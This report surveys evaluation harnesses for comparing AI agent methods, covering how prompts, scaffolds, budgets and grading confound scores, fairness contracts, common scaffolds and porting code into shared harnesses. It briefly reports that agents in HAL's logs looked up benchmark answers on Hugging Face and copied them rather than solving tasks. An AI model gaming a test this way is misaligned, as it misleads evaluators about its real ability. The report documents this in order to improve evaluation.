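# Standardised evaluation harnesses for comparing AI agent methods

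## Why scores from different agent papers cannot be compared directly

An evaluation harness for AI agents is software that runs agents on sets of test tasks under stated conditions, records what happens and scores the outcome. Researchers build these harnesses because scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Each group writes its own prompts, picks its own model provider, sets its own limits on length and time, and marks the answers by its own rules. If one group publishes 72% and another 76% on the same test, the four-point gap may come from a better method, a higher token limit or more lenient marking. The problem tends to grow when several copies of a model work together, since every extra call to the model adds more of these choices.

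### Models, scaffolds and methods

A language model (also called the backbone) turns input text into output text. The software around it, called the scaffold, makes it an agent. The scaffold builds the model's input, carries out any tool calls in the output, retries after errors and determines when to stop. An agent method is a published procedure for solving tasks with one or more model calls, and a scaffold implements it.

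Debate is a simple example. Suppose three agents, all running on the same model, must find the probability that two dice add up to at least nine. In the first round, the scaffold sends the problem to the model three times, in separate message histories, and collects three worked answers. In the second round, it adds the other two answers to each history and asks for a revised solution. A majority vote over the three revisions determines the final answer, so the whole procedure takes six model calls. Debate counts as a multi-agent method because the three instances keep separate histories, even though one model produces all the text. *MASLab* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a debate method among the 24 procedures gathered in one shared codebase.

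The idea behind debate can be stated in one sentence, but running it requires many further decisions that can each change the score. These include the wording of the second-round prompt, the maximum length of a reply, how randomly the model picks its words, and what happens when all three answers differ.

Authors often write their methods in a framework, a general library of parts for building agents, such as LangGraph or smolagents. Using the same framework does not make two results comparable. Ye and colleagues point out that the popular frameworks lack implementations of representative published methods and offer limited support for systematic evaluation. A benchmark provides a fixed set of tasks and a way to check the results. An evaluation harness runs a method on the benchmark by passing it each task, collecting the output of each attempt (a rollout) and scoring it.

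Many papers from 2026 use "harness" to mean the scaffold, which is the software around the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", and lists six parts of the harness, all of which are scaffold: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store, and a verification and governance layer. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) instead calls the software around the model the "scaffold" and the software that runs the evaluation the "harness".

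The words "harness" and "scaffold" are sometimes swapped. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test run "using the Terminus-2 harness, in the Harbor scaffold". *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes Terminus-2 as the scaffold and Harbor as the framework that runs the evaluation. A reader who sees "we held the harness fixed" therefore has to find out whether "harness" refers to software like Terminus-2 or to the framework that runs the evaluation.

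### What goes into a score

A benchmark score is the joint outcome of four things: the tasks *T*, the model *M*, the method *A* and the conditions *C*, where *C* covers everything else that can affect the result. Write it as *s*(*T*, *M*, *A*, *C*). Now let one paper test method A₁ under its conditions C₁, and another test method A₂ under C₂, on the same tasks with the same model. The gap between their published scores splits into two parts:

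s(T, M, A₁, C₁) − s(T, M, A₂, C₂) = [s(T, M, A₁, C₁) − s(T, M, A₂, C₁)] + [s(T, M, A₂, C₁) − s(T, M, A₂, C₂)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the method, which readers want to know, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the conditions. Both contain the term s(T, M, A₂, C₁), the score of the second method under the first paper's conditions. This term cancels out of the sum, so readers cannot recover it from the published scores or tell how much of the gap comes from each bracket. Separating the two effects requires running the missing experiment, which an evaluation harness is designed to make easy.

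Many papers report their own runs of rival methods as baselines. This helps if the re-implementation is faithful and the rival is tuned as thoroughly as the new method. But the measured gain holds under the paper's own test conditions and may shrink or change sign under others, so gains from separate papers cannot be combined to rank the methods.

The conditions that most often differ are these:

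- Prompts, meaning all the instructions around the task itself. AssistantBench, a benchmark of errands on the web, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowers the accuracy of some models, Claude Opus 4.1 among them, which hold back answers even after finding the right information.
- The endpoint, the network address and model name through which a provider serves a model. Two papers can name the same model and still reach different versions of it.
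- Sampling parameters, such as the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each next word is. On newer models the allowance for reasoning belongs here too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens and 59.3% with 128,000.
- Limits on tokens, turns, time and money. These can differ even within one table: on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, some models had 50 turns and a cost cap, while others had 250 turns and no cap.
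- Tools, including which ones the agent has and how long a command may run before the scaffold cuts it off.
- Data preparation: which tasks stay in, and in what form they reach the agent. The research institute behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines.
- Scoring. The answer to the dice problem is 5/18. A rule that compares strings rejects "10/36", and a grader that checks the value accepts it.

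A change in grading alone can change a published score. BrowseComp-Plus tests agents that search a fixed collection of web documents, and its creators released the transcripts of their GPT-5 runs. When Anthropic regraded the same transcripts with a different grading prompt, GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%.

The computing environment also affects scores, but papers often leave it out. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs, tight resource limits, mostly on memory, made results flaky by up to 13%. Doubling the limits after such failures brought infrastructure errors below 1%. Many of the items above are non-algorithmic settings, which affect the score but aren't part of the method a paper proposes.

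Listing the test conditions is necessary, but the list may omit one that affects the score. FinanceAgent, a benchmark from the company Vals AI, sets tasks for an entry-level financial analyst. Vals AI measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 55.2%. Anthropic ran the same model with what its system card calls "the same settings" and got 61.07%. It then raised the context length from 200,000 tokens to a million, halved the number of trials and got 61.03%. Those changes, which any report would list, made almost no difference. Most of the gap of almost six points between the two organisations' results presumably comes from some condition that neither listed.

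### Three cases

Papers on coding agents have for years used MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems with test cases. Ye and colleagues report that three well-known methods prepared its data differently: MapCoder, which splits the work among agents that recall similar problems, plan, write code and debug; Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its failed attempts before trying again; and EvoMAC, which revises its own team of agents as it goes. Data preparation can determine whether the prompt contains the name of the function that the tests will call, or one of the tests themselves, and a problem is easier when the agent has a test to run against. The MBPP scores reported for these methods may therefore come from different versions of the test.

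In the second case the tasks were the same but the scaffolds differed. Before building their leaderboard, HAL, Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on the nine benchmarks they had chosen, which range from web browsing to reproducing scientific papers. Many pairs of model and benchmark had no published result. Some existing scores came from the model alone, without tools. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results from the same scaffold run with four or more of the models on HAL's list. For the other seven, a ranking pieced together from the literature would rank each model together with whatever scaffold its testers had used.

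The third case is a figure that people cite to show how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. They attribute the 9.5-point difference to the change of scaffold alone.

The lower number comes from Scale Labs, part of the company that made the benchmark. Scale Labs lists the model at 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60 points, using a scaffold called SWE-agent. The higher number is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from the leaderboard page of Morph (2026), a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, but the November 2026 version of that page no longer gives it for this model. A chart by Quesma (2026), dated 6 April, does show 55.4% for Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and marks it as self-reported.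 I found no first-hand account of the higher-scoring run.

Other organisations have tested the same model on the same benchmark, and their results fall in between. One set comes from *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026), a post for Augment Code, which makes a competing agent called Auggie.

| Who ran the test | Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-agent | 45.9% |
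| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.75% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Anthropic, with extended thinking | its own set-up | 51.6% |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Anthropic, without extended thinking | its own set-up | 52.0% |
| Untraced, quoted by Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 55.4% |

Claude Code appears twice, with scores more than five points apart, so the name of a scaffold does not fully describe the test conditions. Augment Code's 49.75% deserves some suspicion because the company had a commercial interest in a low score for its rival, but it does say that it ran every agent on the same 731 public problems with the same evaluation pipeline. Switching from SWE-agent to Claude Code adds about four points on Augment's figure and nine and a half on the other, untraced one. Even the four-point gap compares runs by two different organisations. The tasks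 may not match across the whole table either, since Anthropic's card lists the benchmark as having 1,865 problems, most of which are not public.

This model seems to do worse under Scale's scaffold than under the others, because every other row is higher, but the size of the gap is less certain. Zhang and colleagues' best-known illustration compares two numbers from different sources under unmatched conditions, which is the practice their paper warns against. Their argument does not rest on this example alone, as they also ran a controlled experiment.

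### Precedents

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, had a similar problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) tested popular algorithms on simulated robots and found that different public implementations of the same algorithm gave different results. They also ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages differed enough to look like results from different algorithms. A paper comparing five runs of a new method with five runs of an old one could therefore have reported an improvement that was due only to chance. Henderson and colleagues urged researchers to publish all their settings and implementation details, run more trials and test differences for significance.

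Language models got shared harnesses a few years later. The research group EleutherAI published its lm-evaluation-harness in 2021. It stores each benchmark as a task definition, with a prompt template, any worked examples and a scoring rule, and applies that definition to any model the user supplies. HELM, from Stanford University, followed in 2022 and aimed to run every model on every test. According to its creators, earlier work had evaluated the average model on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and they raised this to 96%, testing all 30 models under the same conditions.

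These tools suit tests with one prompt and one reply. The harness writes the prompt, sends it and scores the reply, so it controls nearly every condition listed above. With an agent, the scaffold writes the prompts instead. In the debate example, the scaffold sends six requests and returns one number, and a harness that receives only that number cannot record how many requests were sent. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Henderson and HELM's leader, Percy Liang, add that agents use browsers and command shells over long periods, often use hundreds of thousands of tokens per rollout, and can get stuck in loops. Running a single benchmark one task at a time can take weeks.

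An agent can also give a correct answer without solving the task. Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs and found agents that had looked up the benchmark on the website Hugging Face and copied the answer. A harness that kept only the final answers would have counted those rollouts as successes.

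## Deciding what to hold fixed and what to leave to each method

An evaluation harness holds the test conditions constant, but its designers must first decide what counts as a condition. Prompt wording can skew a comparison of two models, because it may suit one better than the other. When the comparison is between two debate methods, however, the wording may be most of the difference between them, and giving both the same prompt would then come close to testing one method twice.

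### Three questions behind one phrase

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that people use one phrase for several different measurements. In their example, two language models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools, budget and grading, the four-point gap supports a claim about the models, at least in that scaffold. If each model ran in an agent that its own developers had tuned, the gap is between two complete systems, and no one can tell how much of it is due to the models. Running one candidate again under a list of altered conditions, such as a smaller budget, would measure the robustness of its result.

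Two decisions determine which of these claims a score supports. The *candidate boundary* defines which parts of the setup belong to the candidate, and these parts may differ between candidates. The *condition policy* defines how the tester handles everything else, either keeping it the same for all candidates or varying it over a range announced beforehand. Any other difference between runs is a confound.

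| Question | What may differ | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | The model | Scaffold, tools, environment, budget, grading |
| Which complete system is better? | Model and scaffold together | Tasks, environment, grading, rules on resources and safety |
| How robust is a result? | The announced list of conditions | The model or system under test |

The meaning of an experiment depends on which components count as part of what is being evaluated. If only the model is being evaluated, rewording the prompt tests how robust the model's score is. A complete system includes its prompt, so rewording it produces a different system.

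In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues compared 14 models by running each through the same general-purpose scaffold on 50 tasks from τ-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flights and bookings for a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the tasks and DeepSeek R1 solved 10%. Zhu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a commercial agent such as Claude Code would make a poor common scaffold for a test like this, because its makers may have built it around their own models. A rival model's score would then partly measure how well that model fits the agent.

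Most papers on agent methods keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it, which is a slightly different comparison from those in all three questions. In the terms above, they compare systems with the model moved outside the boundary. This boundary is awkward to draw because it runs through the scaffold, which contains both the method and many non-algorithmic settings. Whoever builds the harness has to decide for each setting whether to hold it fixed or leave it to the method.

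### A fairness contract

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, did this sorting for general-purpose agent scaffolds. Their evaluation harness, Contrast, works from what they call a fairness contract, which puts each condition into one of three classes:

- *Locked* conditions follow a rule that the testers lay down in advance. One example is the cap on how much text the model may produce, which no scaffold may raise for itself.
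- *Shared* conditions may take any value, provided that all competitors in a comparison get the same one. The model is an example: all the scaffolds run on Kimi K3 in one comparison and on GPT-6 Astra in another.
- *Native* conditions stay as each scaffold's makers designed them. The system prompt, the standing instructions that open every exchange with the model, is native. Contrast records it and leaves it alone.

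Locked and shared conditions are both the same for every competing method, but locked values are set by a general rule and shared values are chosen for the particular comparison.

In the paper's notation, a run of task *i* with model *k* in scaffold *j* depends on external conditions φᵢₖ and native conditions νᵢⱼₖ. The external conditions have no index *j* because they may change with the task or the model but not with the scaffold. Each model can therefore have the reasoning setting that suits it. Contrast also inspects the requests that reach the model provider to check that they contain the agreed values.

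The test covered six scaffolds, six models and 132 tasks from five benchmarks. Of the 792 task-model pairs, the comparison uses the 691 for which every scaffold produced a valid result. EvoX, the authors' own scaffold, came first with 56.2%. Pi scored 55.9% and Claude Code 55.3%.

EvoX leads Pi by two pairs out of 691, and that lead depends on a scoring rule. Contrast counts a run as failed if it hits the time limit, even when the work left behind passes the benchmark's tests. This happened to Pi six times and to EvoX four times. Had those runs counted as passes, the two scaffolds would have tied at 392. Both rules are defensible and treat all competitors alike, so a contract can be fair in form while the choice of scoring rule still decides first place.

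The choice of models also matters, because a different set of six could easily have produced a different winner. EvoX beat the average of its five rivals by 10.7 points on GLM-5.3 and 7.9 on Kimi K3, but on the other four models the difference was between −1.3 and +0.5. Anthropic's Claude Code did best on Anthropic's Opus 5, and OpenAI's Codex did best on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Contracts of this kind do not equalise the work that goes into the native parts. Developers know their own system and can keep adjusting it until the day of the test; the EvoX build that competed, for example, was a pre-release version. Under-tuned baselines are a known problem whenever the people who run a comparison also have an entry in it.

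### UniACE: one scaffold for every model

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the position paper above, built a harness for comparing models. They moved 7 benchmarks covering 24 domains into it and ran 15 models, generating more than 400,000 rollouts and 5 billion tokens in total.

UniACE splits each benchmark into instructions, tools and an environment. It keeps the benchmark's success criteria but replaces its scaffold with a task-agnostic one that every model shares. The prompts come from the smolagents framework, and the system prompt runs to about 120 lines, including worked examples. The model acts, reads the result and acts again, and periodically gets a separate prompt to review its plan. After a failed action, it receives a message to avoid the same error and, after several attempts, to try something completely different. The rollout ends properly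 only when the model calls the final-answer tool. The temperature is 0, and each agent can take at most 20 steps. For web tasks, UniACE can replace the live web with saved pages.

The authors set their results beside the scores that the models had obtained under the original set-ups. A selection:

| Benchmark and domain | Model | Original score | UniACE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench Database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 | +26.6 |
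| AgentBench Web Shopping | Llama-2-70B | 5.6 | 54.9 | +49.3 |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 | −32.5 |
| τ-bench Retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 | +35.7 |
| τ²-bench Retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 | −35.5 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2 | 85.1 | −11.1 |
| τ²-bench Telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 69.3 | +20.4 |

The scores moved in both directions, so the common scaffold is neither consistently better nor consistently worse than the ones it replaced. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on AgentBench Database, where the agent answers questions by querying a database. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute most of this gain to fewer parsing failures, because their scaffold uses structured tool calls, while the original had the model write its actions as ordinary text and then tried to parse them. The model may therefore have scored higher without getting better at writing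 queries.

On τ-bench Retail, the customer-service benchmark's shop domain, GPT-4o originally led GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, by 41 points, but it trailed by 27 under UniACE. Based on transcripts, the UniACE paper suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often wrote short tool calls that could run immediately, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed the calls or broke the format. This can explain only part of the reversal, because on τ-bench's airline tasks, with the same scaffold, GPT-4o improved on its original score and stayed ahead, 44% to 38%.

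It is hard to tell how much of these shifts the scaffold caused, because the original scores came from other people's runs. DeepSeek-V3.2's original score of 81.1, for example, is from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In τ²-bench a language model plays the customer, and a confused customer can make a competent agent fail. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives exactly the scores that UniACE lists as original, and in those runs DeepSeek-V3.2 played both the customer and the agent. Other developers set up the benchmark differently. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes runs with GPT-4.1 as the customer, a corrected answer key for the airline tasks and an extra instruction to stop the customer from ending conversations wrongly. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Motif 3*, used a Qwen3 model as the customer and allowed 100 steps per attempt in the telecom domain.

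UniACE's limit of 20 steps per agent probably hurt DeepSeek-V3.2 in particular, since the model's developers noticed that it tends to check its work repeatedly and produce very long rollouts. Across UniACE's benchmarks, running out of steps made up 24.5% of the causes assigned to the model's failures, and unparseable output made up another 37.8%. The drop of 35.5 points therefore reflects all the differences between DeepSeek's conditions and UniACE's. Isolating the scaffold's effect would require running the benchmark's original scaffold with UniACE's customer, limits and temperature.

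Zhu, Li and colleagues ran a matched comparison of this kind on a single question from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The question asks for the current headmistress of the school attended by the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team. Gemini-2.5-Flash tried it in BFCL's own scaffold and in UniACE's, with the same search tools and the live web. Both rollouts began with the same three searches, which identified the coach, Emma Hayes. The prompt in BFCL's scaffold instructs the model to reply "I do not know" if it doesn't know the answer, and the scaffold treats any plain text as final. The model gave that reply, which ended the rollout with 17 steps unused. UniACE's scaffold accepts an answer only through the final-answer tool. In that scaffold, the model went on to search for the school and gave the right name after five steps. The scaffolds also differed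 in their prompts, memory format and error messages, so the comparison does not show which part caused the different outcomes, and with only one question the difference could be luck. One plausible explanation is that the "I do not know" instruction in BFCL's answer template gave the model an easy way to stop.

Some of the largest shifts involve old models. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2 date from 2023, and Llama-2 had no training in tool calls, so a scaffold's format could easily cause it to make errors. Five newer models score between 80.7% and 89.5% on τ²-bench Retail in *XYEval* (2026), whereas the best score in that domain under UniACE's scaffold was 59.6%. Models that handle tools reliably may depend less on the scaffold. Survey figures from Guo and colleagues suggest the same for software tasks. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those for Claude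 Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, although the second range mixes two model versions. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The scaffolds differed far more in the number of tokens they used per solved task, by up to a factor of 40.

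### Is a common scaffold neutral?

The main objection to a design like UniACE's is that whoever writes the common scaffold will favour some models over others, perhaps unintentionally. Even a shift of a few points can reorder models that score close together. Calling the result a controlled comparison would then hide the bias.

The controlled experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who argued for disclosing scaffolds, supports the objection. They ran three models of similar strength in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, twice each. A different model came first in each scaffold, so the choice of a standard scaffold could have decided the winner. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal scaffold with 55.0%, Kimi K2.6 in the intermediate one with 59.0%, and GLM-5.1 in the most elaborate one with 65.5%. Chance could explain some of the changes in ranking, since Kimi led by one rollout in 200. But GLM-5.1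 gained 13 points between the minimal and the most elaborate scaffold, compared with 8.5 for each of the others.

The scaffold also affects how large the differences between models appear. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes set-ups by how much the scaffold helps the model. At one extreme, the scaffold carries out every critical step and the model fills in blanks, which raises the average score and makes the models tie. At the other, the model does everything and differences appear, but a weak model may fail at a clerical step, such as copying out the final records, before its judgement is tested. Both set-ups treat every model identically, so evaluators need another criterion for deciding how much help to give.

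Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves, so a model that fails a task in the standard scaffold may solve it in another. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares several scaffolds on the same models using CORE-Bench, whose tasks involve reproducing the results of scientific papers. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one scaffold, so picking the right scaffold for every task would have given a score of 100%.

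*Claw-Eval* (2026) defends a uniform scaffold on practical grounds. Commercial agents change with every release, so nobody can reproduce a score from last month's version. The paper's scaffold contains no prompt, retry rule or other code specific to any model, which anyone can check in the source. The paper also checks whether the scaffold favours Anthropic's Claude models. No family of models led on every measure, and the scaffold rejected fewer badly formed tool calls from some other models than from Claude. These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they would miss a scaffold that gave each Claude model three or four extra points, because Claude could still lose on some measures and other models could still make fewer formatting errors.

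Zhu, Sun and colleagues concede that a reference scaffold is not neutral and may interact differently with different families of models. They argue that it doesn't need to be neutral, so long as the testers declare it, apply it to every model and limit their claim to that configuration. Declaring the scaffold improves on the usual practice because other people can rerun the test, and a critic can change the 20-step limit and see what happens. If the scaffold has to change, Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend running some of the same candidates under both versions to find out whether the scores moved together.

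This reply succeeds for the claim "model A beats model B in this scaffold". Most readers of a leaderboard want to know whether A is the better model, and for that a declared scaffold is still a sample of one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what the small sample costs, using HAL's results on nine benchmarks. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With *n* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, it reaches at most

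σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MA) / *n*]

Here σ²(M) is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and σ²(MA) is the variance from some models working better with particular scaffolds. The formula does not include the number of tasks, so only adding scaffolds can raise the maximum reliability. If the two variances are equal, reliability is at most 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four.

In the HAL data, rankings of complete systems were very reliable, at 0.935 or more on every benchmark. For rankings of the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.841 down to 0.148. The lowest figure was for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, where unlimited additional tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The individual estimates are rough because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues advise testing models in several scaffolds in order to rank them. This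 addresses the charge of bias better than a declaration alone, but each extra scaffold requires another full set of runs.

A harness for comparing methods cannot use UniACE's solution, which replaces a benchmark's own orchestration and prompts with a common scaffold. When Zhu, Li and colleagues moved a bargaining task for groups of agents into UniACE this way, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 72.1 to 38.4. In a test of models, this replacement is a change of conditions, but in a test of multi-agent methods it removes the very things being compared, so the harness has to keep each method's own orchestration and prompts. Any bias then enters through the settings that the harness locks or shares.

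### A debate method, setting by setting

Take the three-agent debate from the previous section. Suppose a harness compares it with self-consistency, a simpler method in which the model answers the same problem several times independently and the most common answer wins. Eight settings of the debate could be sorted like this:

| Setting | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents may search the web | Locked | An agent could look up the answer |
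| Maximum length of one reply | Locked | Neither method depends on a particular limit |
| Model and endpoint | Shared | A better model would help either method |
| Total tokens allowed per problem | Shared | Extra computation can raise a score by itself |
| Number of agents and rounds | Native | It defines the debate |
| Wording of the second-round prompt | Native | It tells agents how to use each other's answers |
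| Temperature | Native | Both methods need answers that differ |
| What happens when all three answers differ | Native | It is part of the voting rule |

The limit on reply length is open to argument because it can affect self-consistency and debate unequally. If the limit cuts off an answer in self-consistency, the method loses one vote. In debate, the truncated answer also goes into the other two agents' histories and may mislead them. The harness should set the limit high enough that few replies reach it, and report how many did.

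Temperature is the hardest setting to classify as fixed or method-specific. UniACE's value of 0 makes sense for comparing models, since it reduces random variation. Here it would undermine both methods, because three debating agents with the same model and prompt would give almost identical first answers, and self-consistency would keep sampling nearly the same answer. The harness could use one higher temperature for both methods. Letting each method keep its own temperature would respect its authors' choice but reintroduce a confound. If debate at a temperature of 1.0 beats self-consistency at 0.5, the difference may come from the temperature, so evaluators should run self-consistency at 1.0 before attributing the gain to debate.

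A method's rule for resolving split votes can hide extra computation. If a six-call debate calls the model once more whenever all the answers differ, it uses a seventh call on the hardest problems. Each method can keep its own rule as long as the extra call counts towards the shared token budget.

Which settings in the table are shared depends on the question. If a tester uses the debate to rank two models, the four native settings become shared, and the model stops being a shared setting because it is now the candidate. To test the debate's robustness, the tester would keep the native settings unchanged and deliberately vary the model or the token budget. Going from three agents to five would not belong in that test, because a debate with five agents is a different candidate.

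## Putting different methods behind one interface

After sorting a debate's settings into locked, shared and native, the testers still have to get the debate's code into the harness. Researchers release their methods as separate programs that use different libraries and take inputs in different forms. One may be a Python function that returns a string, while another runs from the command line and writes its answer to a file. The testers can *port* such a program, rewriting it inside the harness on top of code that all the methods share. Or they can *wrap* it, leaving the original code alone and adding an adapter, a small piece of code that runs the program and reads its output.

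### Porting into shared code

MASLab is a collection of ports. Ye and colleagues turned each method into a Python class that inherits from a common base class, which sends the requests to the model and counts the tokens. The core of each class is an `inference` function that takes one task and returns the method's answer. In simplified form, the three-agent debate would look like this:

```python
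class Debate(BaseMethod):            # the base class supplies call_model
    def inference(self, task):
        first = [self.call_model([task]) for agent in range(3)]
        revised = []
        for i in range(3):
            others = first[:i] + first[i+1:]
            revised.append(
                self.call_model([task, first[i], revision_prompt(others)]))
        return majority_vote(revised)
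```

All six calls go through `call_model`, so the harness can count them and cap the length of every reply without relying on the method. MASLab gives its methods the same token limit and the same time limit for running code. Its main experiments used a default limit of 2,048 tokens and a temperature of 0.5.

Some methods need a preparatory phase. AFlow, for example, uses one model to design a workflow and another to carry it out. For such methods, MASLab adds an `optimization` function, which works on a separate validation set and returns a finished system for `inference` to run. Separating the phases also shows how much each one costs. In one run, Ye and colleagues spent about $19.60 optimising AFlow and $1.49 testing the result.

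### Wrapping the original program

HAL, the leaderboard from Kapoor and colleagues, requires only that a method provide a Python function named `run`. The function receives tasks with their identifiers and returns an answer for each identifier. An adapter for the debate could be this short:

```python
from original_debate import solve

def run(input, **kwargs):
    return {task_id: solve(task["question"], model=kwargs["model"])
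            for task_id, task in input.items()}
```

The prompts, rounds and voting rule all stay in the original `solve`. HAL calls `run` on the tester's machine, in a container (an isolated software environment) or on a rented virtual machine. It can keep the method's libraries separate from the benchmark's, which helps when the benchmark depends on old versions that the method cannot use. HAL uses a logging tool called Weave to record calls made inside `run` through the common model libraries and label them by task. This lets HAL count the debate's six calls even though `run` returns only the answer.

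Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MASEval*, describe a library for comparing whole agent systems built in different frameworks. Its `AgentAdapter` needs two functions, one that runs the agent and one that returns the message history. Following the example in MASEval's *Getting Started* guide, the debate's adapter would be:

```python
class DebateAdapter(AgentAdapter):
    def _run_agent(self, query):
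        return self.agent.solve(query)

    def get_messages(self):
        return self.agent.histories
```

The second function works only if the debate program still has its three histories after the vote. If the program discards them, someone has to edit the original code or write a more complex adapter that captures them.

MASEval takes every task through five phases:

1. *Setup* creates the environment, the tools, any simulated user, the agents and the evaluators, and registers them for logging.
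2. *Execute* runs the agents.
3. *Collect* gathers the logs of all registered components, with a separate message history for each agent.
4. *Evaluate* computes the scores from these logs.
5. *Report* stores the scores, logs and configuration, then clears the register for the next repetition.

Because scoring comes after collection, an evaluator can check intermediate steps, such as whether an agent used the right tool, as well as the final answer.

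Users start Claude Code and similar agents from the command line, so an adapter may have no Python function to call. *AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation harness that handles both these agents and those that can be called from Python. It separates the benchmark, the environment and what the paper calls the "harness" (in this report's terms, the scaffold plus its adapter). The benchmark packs each task into a standard bundle of prompts, tools and files, and the adapter returns a standard record of the answer and the steps taken. Simple agents run inside AgentCompass's own process, while Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenHands run as separate programs in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the machine.

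On software tasks, AgentCompass gives the agent a copy of the code repository, with instructions to write its changes to a file. The benchmark can then apply those changes to a clean copy and run the tests there. A debate program that only worked from the command line would fit the same pattern, reading the problem from one file and writing its answer to another.

### What a port changes

Ye and colleagues list in an appendix what they altered while porting. Four of the changes show how far a port can move from the released program:

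| Method | Official code | MASLab's port |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Did not run as released, and often failed to pick out the answers | Runs, and uses a language model to combine the final answers |
| MetaGPT, a simulated software team | Agents share a communication system | Agents work in a fixed line |
| OWL-Roleplaying, built for the assistant benchmark GAIA | Uses the web heavily, at a high cost in tokens | Has fewer retries and tighter limits on web use |
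| MapCoder | Uses a copy of the coding test HumanEval with example test cases prepared in advance | Extracts the test cases from the original prompts |

Ye and colleagues report that repairing debate raised its score significantly because the program no longer crashed. The repair reasonably replaced a broken string operation with a language model that combines the answers. However, the model may do more than count votes, since it can also judge which answer looks best. With Llama-3.3-70B, the repaired debate averaged 62.4% over ten benchmarks, against 58.9% for a single call. Some of that gain may come from using a model to combine the answers, and giving self-consistency the same final step would show how much.

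OWL's case is more troubling because Ye and colleagues compared the OWL port with their own method, ReAct-MASLab. On GAIA with GPT-4.1, ReAct-MASLab scored 46.1% and the port 33.9%, and ReAct-MASLab used less than half as many tokens. Both methods had the same tools and a limit of 12 turns. However, Ye and colleagues had cut OWL's retries and web use to save money, and 45% of the port's failures came from tool-use errors, some of which the original program might have recovered from. The results are a reasonably fair comparison of the two programs in MASLab, but weak evidence about OWL as its developers released it.

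### Checking a port against the original

Ye and colleagues checked their ports by comparing intermediate outputs with those of the official code, step by step. Their port of ADAS, in which a model designs new agents, gave the same output as the original with the temperature at zero and GPT-3.5 as the working model. For AFlow they compared scores, and the port reached 65.20% on the test set, against 65.06% for the official code.

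Testing AFlow cost $2.23 with the official code and $1.49 with the port, a third less, although accuracy was almost the same. The two versions therefore did not do the same work. The optimisation involves chance, so it may have produced a different workflow in each version. Either way, similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar cost, and people often want to know what a multi-agent method costs.

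A step-by-step comparison can also miss errors in code that rarely runs. Suppose the ported debate mishandles problems on which all three agents disagree, and they all disagree on one problem in twenty. A check on ten problems has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never reaching the faulty code. Errors in timeout and retry code are easy to miss for the same reason.

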